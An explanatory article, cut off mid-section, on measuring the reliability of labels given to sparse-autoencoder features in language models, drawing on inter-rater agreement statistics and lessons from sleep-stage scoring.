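# Reliable labels for the features of AI models, with lessons from sleep scoring

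## Feature labels, sleep stages and what reliability means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in this field often split the network's internal activity into *features*, each active on some inputs and not on others, and give each feature a short verbal *label*, such as "plural nouns". A label is a judgement by a person or, more often, a language model about what the pieces of text that activate the feature have in common. Another person or model, or the same one given other pieces of text, might have chosen a different label.

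Sleep medicine has dealt with a similar problem for more than half a century. Specialists read overnight recordings of the brain, eyes and muscles and use written rules to assign each half-minute to one of five stages. They sometimes disagree, and sleep researchers have measured how often and over which stages. Interpretability researchers have only begun to measure disagreement over feature labels, so sleep medicine is a sensible place to look for methods and warnings.

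### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. A single position in that list, called a neuron, tends to be hard to interpret because most neurons are active in largely unrelated contexts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

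Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set out the general form. An encoder turns the model's activity *h* into a list of coefficients *z*, which is longer than *h* but consists almost entirely of zeros. A decoder then rebuilds the activity as

ĥ = b + Dz

where each column of *D* is one direction in the model's activity and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps *z* sparse. Neither part of that objective has anything to do with meaning. An SAE can do well on both and still contain features that match no idea a person would recognise, so somebody has to look at the features and judge.

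*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives the usual size of a dictionary as 100,000 to ten million features per model. Only a few are active at once, fewer than 60 at any one token in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied. Some researchers skip the SAE and label neurons directly, which may be less of a compromise than it once seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in one common type of layer are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The word "feature" therefore covers single neurons as well as directions.

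Nobody can label a million features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2, and OpenAI published the labels. Most labelling of SAE features now uses the same method.

### From active windows to a label score

Suppose an SAE contains a feature that becomes active when somebody returns something to its owner. (The feature and its numbers are invented.) A researcher who doesn't yet know what activates the feature runs the model over a large collection of text (Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens), records where the feature is active, and cuts out short excerpts, or *windows*, around those places.

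| Window | Most active word | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| The airline refunded the full fare | refunded | 9 |
| The shop refunded my deposit on Friday | refunded | 8 |
| He repaid the loan in March | repaid | 7 |
| She gave the painting back to the museum | back | 5 |
| The finder returned my umbrella | returned | 3 |

A language model, the *explainer*, reads some of these windows and writes the label. If it is given only the three strongest, it will probably write something like "refunds and repayments of money", which describes those windows fairly but is too narrow for the feature. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 windows of 32 tokens for each feature and found the same pattern in real SAEs. Labels written from the most active windows alone were concise and specific but failed on windows with weaker activity. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activity sometimes produced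 labels too broad to mean much.

A second model, the *judge*, then tests the label on further windows to produce the *label score*. Many papers call the label an "explanation" and the judge a "scorer". Three tests are common.

In *simulation*, the judge reads the label and predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity, with the tokens of all windows pooled. Predictions unrelated to the true activity would score about 0. For example, suppose the true activity in "The shop refunded my deposit on Friday" is 8 on "refunded", 2 on "deposit" and 0 elsewhere. A judge with the money label might predict 9 and 6 for those two words and 0 for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.93. Suppose a second window, "She gave the painting back to the museum", has true activity of 3 on "gave" and 5 on "back". The judge predicts 0 throughout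 because the sentence doesn't mention money, and the correlation over both windows falls to 0.73.

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that the token-by-token version costs about thirty times as much as two simpler tests they introduced. One of these is *detection*, in which the judge reads the label and a whole window and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Suppose the judge gets ten windows, and the feature is active in five of them. Three of the active windows are about money, and two are about other things that somebody gave back. With the money label, the judge answers correctly on all five inactive windows and on three of the five active ones. Averaging the two rates gives a balanced accuracy of 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. If the researcher had happened to pick five active windows about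 money, the score would have been 1.0 for the same label and feature. Each random selection of windows is a *draw*, and the score can change considerably from one draw to another.

The other test that needs little compute is *fuzzing*. The judge sees a window with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit the label. In active windows the marked tokens are those where the feature is active, and in inactive windows the program picks which tokens to mark. A label can score differently on fuzzing and detection. For example, if a feature is active on the word "back" only where somebody returns something, the label "the word 'back'" will do well on fuzzing, because the marks in active windows fall on that word. It will do worse on detection, because the judge will also say yes to windows about back pain.

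Test designers also choose the make-up of the test items. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes the fuzzing items stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Each feature has twenty active windows and five inactive ones. An active window is 17 tokens long and its strongest token is usually the ninth, which makes it possible to score highly without using the label.

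### Naming, fitting and being interpretable at all

Discussions of "how good the labels are" often conflate three judgements: what to call a feature, whether a given example fits a name, and whether the feature is interpretable at all. The explainer names the feature, and the judge decides whether examples fit the name. A label score depends on both of them and on the feature itself, so a score may be low because the feature is not interpretable, because the explainer missed the pattern, or because the judge misapplied a good label.

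Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use an intruder test to check whether a feature is interpretable without having to name it. The evaluator sees five windows, four on which the feature is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time on average. They argue that a person can grasp what a set of examples has in common without being able to say it in a sentence, and that the usual procedure wrongly counts such a feature as uninterpretable.

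Raters can agree on any one of these judgements and disagree on the others. For the giving-back feature, everyone might spot the intruder at once, and so agree that the feature is interpretable, but label it differently, as "refunds", "returning property" or "restoring things to how they were". For another feature, ten explainers might all write "formal language", while the judges split over which windows count as formal. Two differently worded labels, such as "refunds" and "getting money back", can also lead a judge to sort every window the same way. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which judgement the raters were making.

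### A night of sleep in 30-second pieces

To record a night's sleep, technicians place electrodes on the scalp for brain waves (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), near the eyes for eye movements, and on the chin for muscle tone. A *scorer* then divides the recording into 30-second *epochs* and assigns one sleep stage to each. The resulting chart shows the sleep cycles and gives figures such as total sleep time and the time taken to fall asleep (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023, *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*). Seven hours of recording make 840 epochs. Scoring one night takes one to three hours, according to *Staging by the Book* (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

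Allan Rechtschaffen and Anthony Kales published the first widely adopted rules in 1968, in a manual meant to make results from different laboratories comparable. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) replaced it with its own manual in 2007. The table lists the main signs of each stage under the 2007 rules, based on *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008). The AASM (2023) has since issued a third version of its manual, and the five stages remain in use.

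| Stage | Main signs |
|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm (8–13 waves a second, at the back of the head) for more than half the epoch; or blinks, reading movements of the eyes, or rapid eye movements with normal or high chin tone |
| N1 | Weak, mixed brain waves, mostly 4–7 a second, in place of alpha for more than half the epoch; slow eye movements; brief sharp waves over the top of the head |
| N2 | A sleep spindle (a burst of 11–16 waves a second lasting at least half a second) or a K-complex (a large sharp wave down and up that stands out from the background) |
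| N3 | Large slow waves, 0.5–2 a second, for at least 20% of the epoch |
| REM | Rapid eye movements with very low chin tone |

One epoch can show signs of several stages, so the order of checking matters. Hardarson and colleagues, who turned the rules into a computer program, check for N3 first, then wake, REM, N2 and N1, and stop at the first stage whose criteria the epoch meets. The stage can also depend on neighbouring epochs. An epoch with neither a spindle nor a K-complex is still N2 if it continues a stretch that began with one. If two stages share an epoch, the scorer records the one that fills more of it.

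These are detailed rules, with thresholds in hertz, microvolts and percentages, and trained scorers who follow them still differ.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far a judgement stays the same when the rater, the occasion or some arbitrary part of the procedure changes. *Validity* is how far the judgement captures what it is meant to capture. The giving-back feature shows how a label can be reliable without being valid. If ten explainers see only the three strongest windows, all ten may well write "refunds of money". That label would be wrong despite their perfect agreement, because the feature is also active on paintings and umbrellas. Adding more explainers would not help, since they would all see the same three windows.

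Real labels go wrong in this direction too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, treating each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the strings that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. A label can be useful without meeting such a strict standard, but the result shows that confidence in a label is a poor guide to its accuracy.

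A label can also be true but too general to identify a particular feature. McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, across two models and 18 layers. It may be accurate for each of them and earn a high label score each time, but a reader can't tell from it which of the 101 features it describes. The experts had concentrated on a small area of grammar, so a random sample of features would probably show less repetition. Still, the labels averaged about three words, which limits how many distinct descriptions are available for a million features.

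Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about the feature and grade the evidence for its validity. A label that rests only on selected active windows has weak support. Support is moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen windows, both active and inactive. It is stronger if the label survives testing with counterexamples and with inactive windows chosen to look like active ones, and if it distinguishes the feature from similar features.

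Reliability should be checked before validity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) study whether label scores are consistent and leave open whether they capture interpretability, reasoning that consistency is a precondition for any claim of validity. That seems right, because if a feature scores 0.9 on one draw of windows and 0.5 on the next, we can't yet treat either number as a measurement of the feature.

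### Why compare the two

Both tasks start from signals that vary by degree. A feature's activity runs from zero upwards, and weak activity is harder to interpret. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, accuracy was up to 20% higher on windows from the top tenth of a feature's activity than on windows from the bottom tenth. Sleep also changes by degrees, and its changes don't line up with the 30-second epochs used in scoring. In *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs*, Follin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) attribute that length to paper recordings, where one sheet held 30 seconds. When an experienced scorer in their study worked in 5-second pieces instead, stage changes rose from 0.21 to 1.70 a minute. Some of the extra changes may come from the scorer's inconsistency, since one person did all the scoring. But an earlier, smaller study they cite also found more than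 one stage in about 15% of 30-second epochs.

The rater still has to give a single answer. An epoch is scored N3 if slow waves take up 21% of it, but not if they take up 19%. Similarly, a judge has to decide whether a window about a shop that offers store credit fits "refunds of money". Some of these items are *equivocal cases*, which show signs of more than one category, and competent raters may disagree about them without either having made a mistake.

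Sleep scoring also has no answer key independent of the raters. De Chazal, Mazzotti and Cistulli (2022) write in *Automated sleep staging algorithms* that sleep analysis has "no true gold standard", and that scoring by hand is the standard partly for that reason. Nikkonen and colleagues compared ten scorers against the majority vote of the same ten. The situation is a little better for features, because their activity is recorded and researchers can use it to mark a judge's answers in a detection test right or wrong. But there is no list of correct labels for the features of a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that researchers can check an SAE against known features only in synthetic data, where they put the features in themselves.

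Sleep scorers only decide which of five stages an epoch fits. They don't have to name the stages, because committees settled the names in 1968 and 2007. Measurements of agreement in sleep scoring are therefore most relevant to the judge's work and much less relevant to the explainer's.

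## Statistics for measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 windows and say whether each one fits the label "refunds of money". The simplest measure of their agreement is *raw agreement*, the share of windows on which they give the same answer. Any report on agreement should include it, but it can be high just because both judges usually say no. If each judge says yes to a random 2% of the windows, they will agree on about 96%.

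Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that correct raw agreement for chance. They differ mainly in their definition of chance agreement and can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort items into categories:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same rate of yes answers but gave them independently of the other rater. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, then

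pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so kappa is the share of that improvement the raters achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. With five sleep stages instead of two answers, pₑ is the sum of five products, one for each stage.

### More raters, ordered scales and missing ratings

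Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to many raters in 1971. For each window, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters say yes and one says no, one pair in three agrees. The average share over all windows is pₒ. To calculate pₑ, the researcher pools all the answers, squares each category's share and adds the squares. With three raters and two possible answers, at least one pair always agrees, so raw agreement can't fall below a third. For this reason, Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend reporting the lowest value a coefficient could take.

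Some rating scales have an order. In one of the tests that van der Ben and colleagues used, the judge rates each window 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly it expresses the concept in the label. A disagreement between 0 and 2 is worse than one between 1 and 2, but plain kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. It divides the observed weighted disagreement by the amount expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. With quadratic weights, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters graded AI models on several scales, and on the scale with the most disagreements they were never more than one level apart. Weighted kappa on that scale was 0.912, and plain kappa was lower. Weighted kappa suits sleep stages less well, because wake, N1, N2 and N3 run from light to deep but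 REM has no natural place in the order.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole collection. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for instance as 0 or 1 for unordered categories and as a squared difference for numbers. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each rater has rated only some of the features. Filling the gaps with zeros would turn every missing answer into a "no". When every rater has answered yes or no on every window, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction that shrinks toward zero as the number of ratings grows.

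### The intraclass correlation for label scores

With label scores, we want to know whether the features that score high with one judge, or on one draw of windows, also score high with another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The between-feature variance comes from stable differences between features, and the within-feature variance comes from changes in one feature's score when the test is repeated. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeated scores for the same feature vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If a researcher then keeps only the features with the best labels, and their scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC drops to 0.2 even though the test is as noisy as before. An ICC therefore describes a test on a particular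 set of features and may not carry over to another set.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions. Van der Ben and colleagues use ICC(1,1) for random draws, because the third draw for one feature has no connection to the third draw for another. They use ICC(2,1) for explainers, because the same explainers label every feature. In its usual form, ICC(2,1) also falls if one judge scores every feature 0.2 lower than another judge does, while an ordinary correlation would stay the same.

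| Judgement | Form of the answer | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Does this window fit the label? | Yes or no | Cohen's kappa for two judges, Fleiss' kappa for more |
| How clearly does it fit? | 0, 1 or 2 | Weighted kappa |
| Is this feature interpretable? | Yes or no | Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa |
| Which sleep stage is this epoch? | One of five | Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, overall and for each stage |
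| Any of these, with ratings missing | As above | Krippendorff's alpha |
| How well does the label predict activity? | A score | ICC |
| What should the feature be called? | Free text | None directly |

### When one answer is rare

Most windows of ordinary text don't fit most labels, and chance agreement rises as one answer becomes rarer. Suppose each judge marks 20 of the 1,000 windows as fitting, and 10 of these are the same. The judges agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 98%. But chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and

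κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

If each judge instead marks 500 windows and the two judges differ on 20, raw agreement is still 98%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa is 0.96.

The combination of high agreement and low kappa, which statisticians often call a paradox, looks less strange when we consider that, in the rare case, one judge rejected half of the windows the other picked out. Anybody looking for windows about refunds would care much more about that disagreement than about the 970 easy windows.

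The same judges can therefore get very different kappas on different tests. Suppose each judge says yes to 95% of the windows that really fit and to 1% of those that don't, and they make their mistakes independently. On a test where half the windows fit, raw agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.89. On text where 2% of the windows fit, raw agreement rises to 98% but kappa falls to 0.62. Tests of labels usually contain far more active windows than ordinary text does, so kappa is likely to be higher on such a test than on ordinary text.

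In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied the records that AI agents leave while working on scientific problems. A language model annotated each record, marking steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and linking them. Three experts then checked the annotations for 25 records. The experts agreed on 92.6% of 2,492 paired judgements, but kappa was 0.067.

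The figures for individual pairs of experts show how this happened. Two of the experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 annotated steps with a kappa of −0.006, which is possible only if they never rejected the same step. For another pair, the percentages imply that one expert rejected about 39 of some 540 steps and the other about four, with no overlap. Ríos-García and colleagues correctly attribute the low kappa to the rarity of rejections. The experts agreed that nearly every step was correct, but they rejected so few that the data can hardly show whether they would recognise the same mistakes.

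In the extreme case, one rater gives the same answer throughout, and kappa is exactly 0 however often the other rater agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* gives 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed in all 14 cases. When raters agree perfectly, kappa is 1, or undefined (0/0) if both used a single score throughout, so this 0.00 must have been assigned by convention.

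Weighted kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators graded the form of legal summaries on an ordered scale. They gave identical grades 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11.

### PABAK, AC1 and separate agreement

*PABAK*, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at one half whatever the raters do. For yes-or-no answers this gives

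PABAK = 2pₒ − 1

PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale, so it is 0.96 for both the rare case above and the balanced one. Ríos-García and colleagues rely on a PABAK of 0.853, which adds no information to their raw agreement of 92.6%.

The statistician Kilem Gwet's *AC1* has a more elaborate justification. It has the same form as kappa, but replaces pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' rates of yes answers. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess at random on others, with yes and no equally likely. If either rater guesses, the two answers match half the time, so the chance term is half the share of items that involve a guess. That share is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), which is largest when yes and no are equally common.

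Gwet objects that kappa computes chance agreement from all the ratings, as if the raters had made every one of them at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts this with a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. A low kappa may then correctly reflect that the items give raters little to distinguish. Gwet's AC1 has nevertheless become popular, helped by *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which tested both measures on diagnoses of personality disorder and had Gwet as a co-author.

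The most thorough criticism of AC1 is by Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate π of yes answers would *disagree*. As one answer becomes rarer, this probability falls and AC1 rises, even though the raters become more likely to agree by chance. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow, which still leaves them agreeing on 80% of items. Kappa is −0.11, and AC1 is 0.76.

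Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who answered independently and said yes 20% of the time. A kappa with pooled rates was about 0, PABAK was 0.36 and AC1 was 0.53. They don't regard this as a failure of AC1, because zero means something different for each coefficient, and they advise researchers to choose a coefficient before seeing the results. They also cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample when samples were small and one answer was rare. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show whether the raters did better than chance.

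Another remedy is to report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. If both raters say yes to *a* items, both say no to *d* items, and they differ on *b* + *c* items, then

agreement on yes = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on no = 2d / (2d + b + c)

The table applies all these measures to the two cases above and to a pair of judges who each mark 20 windows at random.

| Measure | Each marks 20, 10 shared | Each marks 500, 20 differ | Each marks 20 at random |
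|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Agreement on no | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

AC1 is as high for the random judges as for the judges in the balanced case, who agree on nearly everything, so it seems unsuitable for rare labels. Agreement on yes separates the cases well, and it nearly equals kappa when yes answers are rare.

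Reporting agreement separately for each answer can show where raters disagree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged whether the condition of the left eye in each of 60 dogs allowed breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, with a kappa of 0.18. Agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no", so the examiners disagreed mainly about which dogs to exclude, and the purpose of the examination was to identify those dogs.

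Separate figures for yes and no do not correct for chance, so two raters who each say yes at random to 90% of items reach 0.9 agreement on yes. The safest practice is to publish kappa, both separate figures, and the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Verbal grades for kappa

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Other scales use different cutoffs. The 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes is "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale and "poor" on two others.

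The bands also don't account for the mix of items. The hypothetical judges with fixed error rates would be rated "almost perfect" on a balanced test and barely "substantial" on ordinary text. The bands were meant for kappa, so Vach and Gerke object to the common practice of using them for AC1, which usually gives higher values. The thresholds for the ICC are conventions too. Van der Ben and colleagues call 0.75 good and anything under 0.5 poor, but add that lower values can be acceptable for some purposes.

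### Comparing labels written in free text

Kappa requires fixed categories, but explainers write free-form labels. Counting only identical labels as agreement would treat "refunds" and "getting money back" as a disagreement. Researchers can work around this in several ways.

The easiest method is to compare the wording of labels by *embedding similarity*. A small language model turns each label into a list of numbers, and a program measures the angle between the two lists. This takes almost no effort even for a million labels, and it recognises many synonyms. However, the score has no natural zero. Two labels may have a similarity of 0.85 simply because both are short phrases about grammar, so a researcher should also calculate the similarity between labels for unrelated features. Labels with similar wording can also fit different windows, as "refunds" and "refunds of deposits" do. Van der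 Ben and colleagues found that similarity between labels stayed high even where label scores were unstable.

Another approach is to map each label to an entry in a *codebook*, a fixed list of categories, and then calculate kappa or alpha. This restores the correction for chance and makes it possible to see which categories raters confuse. But the person or model doing the mapping is another rater who can be inconsistent. The codebook also limits how fine the distinctions can be. With a single entry for "money", labels about refunds, prices and debts would all count as the same.

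*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of overlapping entries. Annotators matched sellers' own descriptions of equipment in car adverts to entries in the manufacturer's catalogue, choosing from about 16 candidates for each description. They could choose several, because a catalogue may list the same equipment under more than one name. Two annotators chose exactly the same set only 52.5% of the time, but kappa, calculated from a separate yes or no for each candidate, was 0.641. Alpha was 0.556, using a distance between sets that treats a missing entry as a smaller disagreement than a completely different choice. In most of the disagreements, one annotator had linked an entry that the other left out. A codebook for features would probably have the same problem unless its entries were mutually exclusive.

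Testing whether two labels make the same predictions on new windows comes closest to comparing their meanings. The researcher has the same judge sort the same windows with each label, then calculates kappa between the two sets of answers. The giving-back feature, for example, had ten test windows, of which three were about money and two about other things returned. With the label "refunds of money" the judge accepts three windows, and with "giving something back" it accepts five. The answers match on eight windows, and kappa is 0.6. If all five active windows had been about money, the answers would have matched on all ten, and the two labels would have seemed equivalent.

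As the example shows, this method depends on having windows that can separate the labels. It also depends on a consistent judge. A judge that gives inconsistent answers to one label will make two labels look different, so the researcher should run the same label twice to see how much agreement is possible. Comparing the labels' overall scores is not enough, because two labels that each classify eight windows out of ten correctly may fail on different windows and agree on only six. Van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased each label three times and scored all four versions on the same windows. This design is good for testing whether scores depend on wording, but the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which they acknowledge may have made the scores look more stable.

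The test on new windows deserves the most weight of these methods, because people use labels to predict what a feature does. Embedding similarity is good enough for finding pairs of labels that clearly differ.

### Confidence intervals when windows come in clusters

A study with 50 features and 20 windows per feature has 1,000 windows, but usually much less information than 1,000 unrelated windows would give. If a label is vague, the judges will tend to disagree on many of that feature's windows together. The usual correction is the *design effect*:

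design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of windows per feature and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on two windows of the same feature. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.2 the design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 windows are worth about 208 independent ones. If raw agreement is 90%, a calculation that ignores the clusters gives a 95% interval of 88% to 92%. The corrected interval is 86% to 94%.

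A *cluster bootstrap* is easier to use for kappa. A program draws 50 features at random from the 50 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the windows of each feature it draws. It calculates kappa, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Kowalska and colleagues did this with dogs as the clusters, since each dog had two eyes. The pooled kappa was 0.60, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.79. The same reasoning applies to sleep, where hundreds of epochs come from one sleeper.

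Menzner and Leidner add that resampling should cover the raters as well as the items. Two judges are a very small sample for a claim about judges in general, however many windows they rate. Gwet showed in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula built into several statistics packages is not valid for confidence intervals.

Pooling features can distort kappa. Suppose two judges each say yes to a random 90% of the windows for one feature, and to a random 10% of the windows for another. Within each feature, their kappa is 0. But if the researcher pools equal numbers of windows from both, raw agreement is 82%, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.64. The pooled kappa is higher only because both judges say yes more often for the first feature, since within each feature they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers should check agreement within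 each feature as well as the pooled figure.

### Averaging several ratings

Averaging reduces noise, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

r(k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In one of the models that van der Ben and colleagues tested, detection scores had an ICC of 0.178 across random draws, with an explainer writing a new label for each draw. By the formula, an average over five draws would have a reliability of 0.52, and it would take 14 draws to reach 0.75. The 95% interval for the ICC runs from 0.126 to 0.232, so the number of draws needed for 0.75 could be anywhere from 10 to 21. If the ICC for a single draw is zero, averaging more draws won't raise the reliability.

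The formula assumes that the ratings are equally good and that their errors are independent. Bayesian models for pooling ratings can relax the assumption of equal quality. Dependent errors are harder to handle, because judges built on the same language model may misread a label in the same way, and averaging their scores will not remove the mistake.

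## Studies in which people label or rate the same features

Kappa and similar coefficients require at least two people to judge the same feature independently. Interpretability researchers have often asked people to rate features, but usually to find out whether one kind of feature is easier to understand than another. Researchers with that goal are tempted to use every rating on a new feature, so the SAE rating studies of 2023 and 2024 contain many human ratings but very little information about how reliable they are.

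### Rating studies of 2023 and 2024

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared SAE features with neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure, so co-author Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons blind. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well the feature's activity fitted it, how well the feature's effect on the next word fitted it, and how specific the explanation was. Jermyn looked at examples from the whole range of activity, divided into 11 intervals, and scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

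A gap that large probably doesn't come from one person's taste. But a single rater gives no measure of agreement, and another person might have given the same features a median of 8.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used several raters, but no two of them seem to have rated the same feature. The study compared a new type of SAE with the standard one. Raters saw features in random order, wrote an explanation where they could, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable. For one language model, five raters each rated one feature from each of 30 SAEs, which makes 150 ratings, and the study reports 150 features. For another model, seven raters produced eight ratings for each of 24 SAEs, which makes 192, and the study reports 192 features. The numbers of ratings and features match only if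 each feature had one rater.

Each rater judged both types of SAE, and the analysis compared ratings by the same person, so a lenient rater raised the ratings of both types equally. But this design can't show whether a second person would have said "yes" to the same features.

In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used nearly the same procedure on 81 SAEs of three types. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, for 405 ratings in all. The description doesn't specify whether the raters judged the same feature from each SAE or different ones, but the confidence intervals treat the ratings as independent draws, which suggests different features. The results compare the distribution of answers across the three types of SAE but don't compare the raters with one another.

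The lack of figures for agreement between raters matters because both studies found the types of SAE about equally interpretable, and unreliable ratings make differences look smaller. Suppose 80% of the features in one SAE are interpretable and 60% in another, and that raters answer correctly half the time and toss a coin otherwise. They will say yes to 65% and 55%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 10. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a difference of 0.13 in favour of the new type, on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. Without a figure for agreement, we can't tell how much noise in the ratings has reduced this difference.

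For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, two of the paper's authors "collectively inspected" 30 randomly chosen features from each of 14 SAEs. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all of the 20 strongest examples and throughout a random selection of weaker ones. Discussing the features together may well have improved their verdicts, but it left no record of where the two would have differed.

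The paper gives a confidence interval for each SAE. In one layer, 60% of the features were interpretable, with an interval from 41% to 77%. The interval accounts for chance in which 30 features were sampled but not for the choice of raters, though Kissane and colleagues expect that they made mistakes, both by seeing patterns that weren't there and by missing abstract ones.

Marks, Rager and colleagues used a larger pool of people in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They call their raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Each rater described a feature in words and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8. The SAE features with the most influence on one classification task averaged 81.5. Marks and colleagues do not say how many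 people rated each feature or how closely they agreed. They expect that a random sample of people would have varied more.

If a second person had rated just 30 of the features in any of these studies, the researchers could have estimated kappa to within about 0.2, which is enough to tell good agreement from poor.

### Two researchers and 40 features

In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had two people judge the same features independently. The paper introduces an AI agent that describes each feature in three parts: the text that activates it, the words that become more likely when a researcher artificially increases its activity, and how the two are connected. In their example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely, so its function is to lead from cats to affectionate language.

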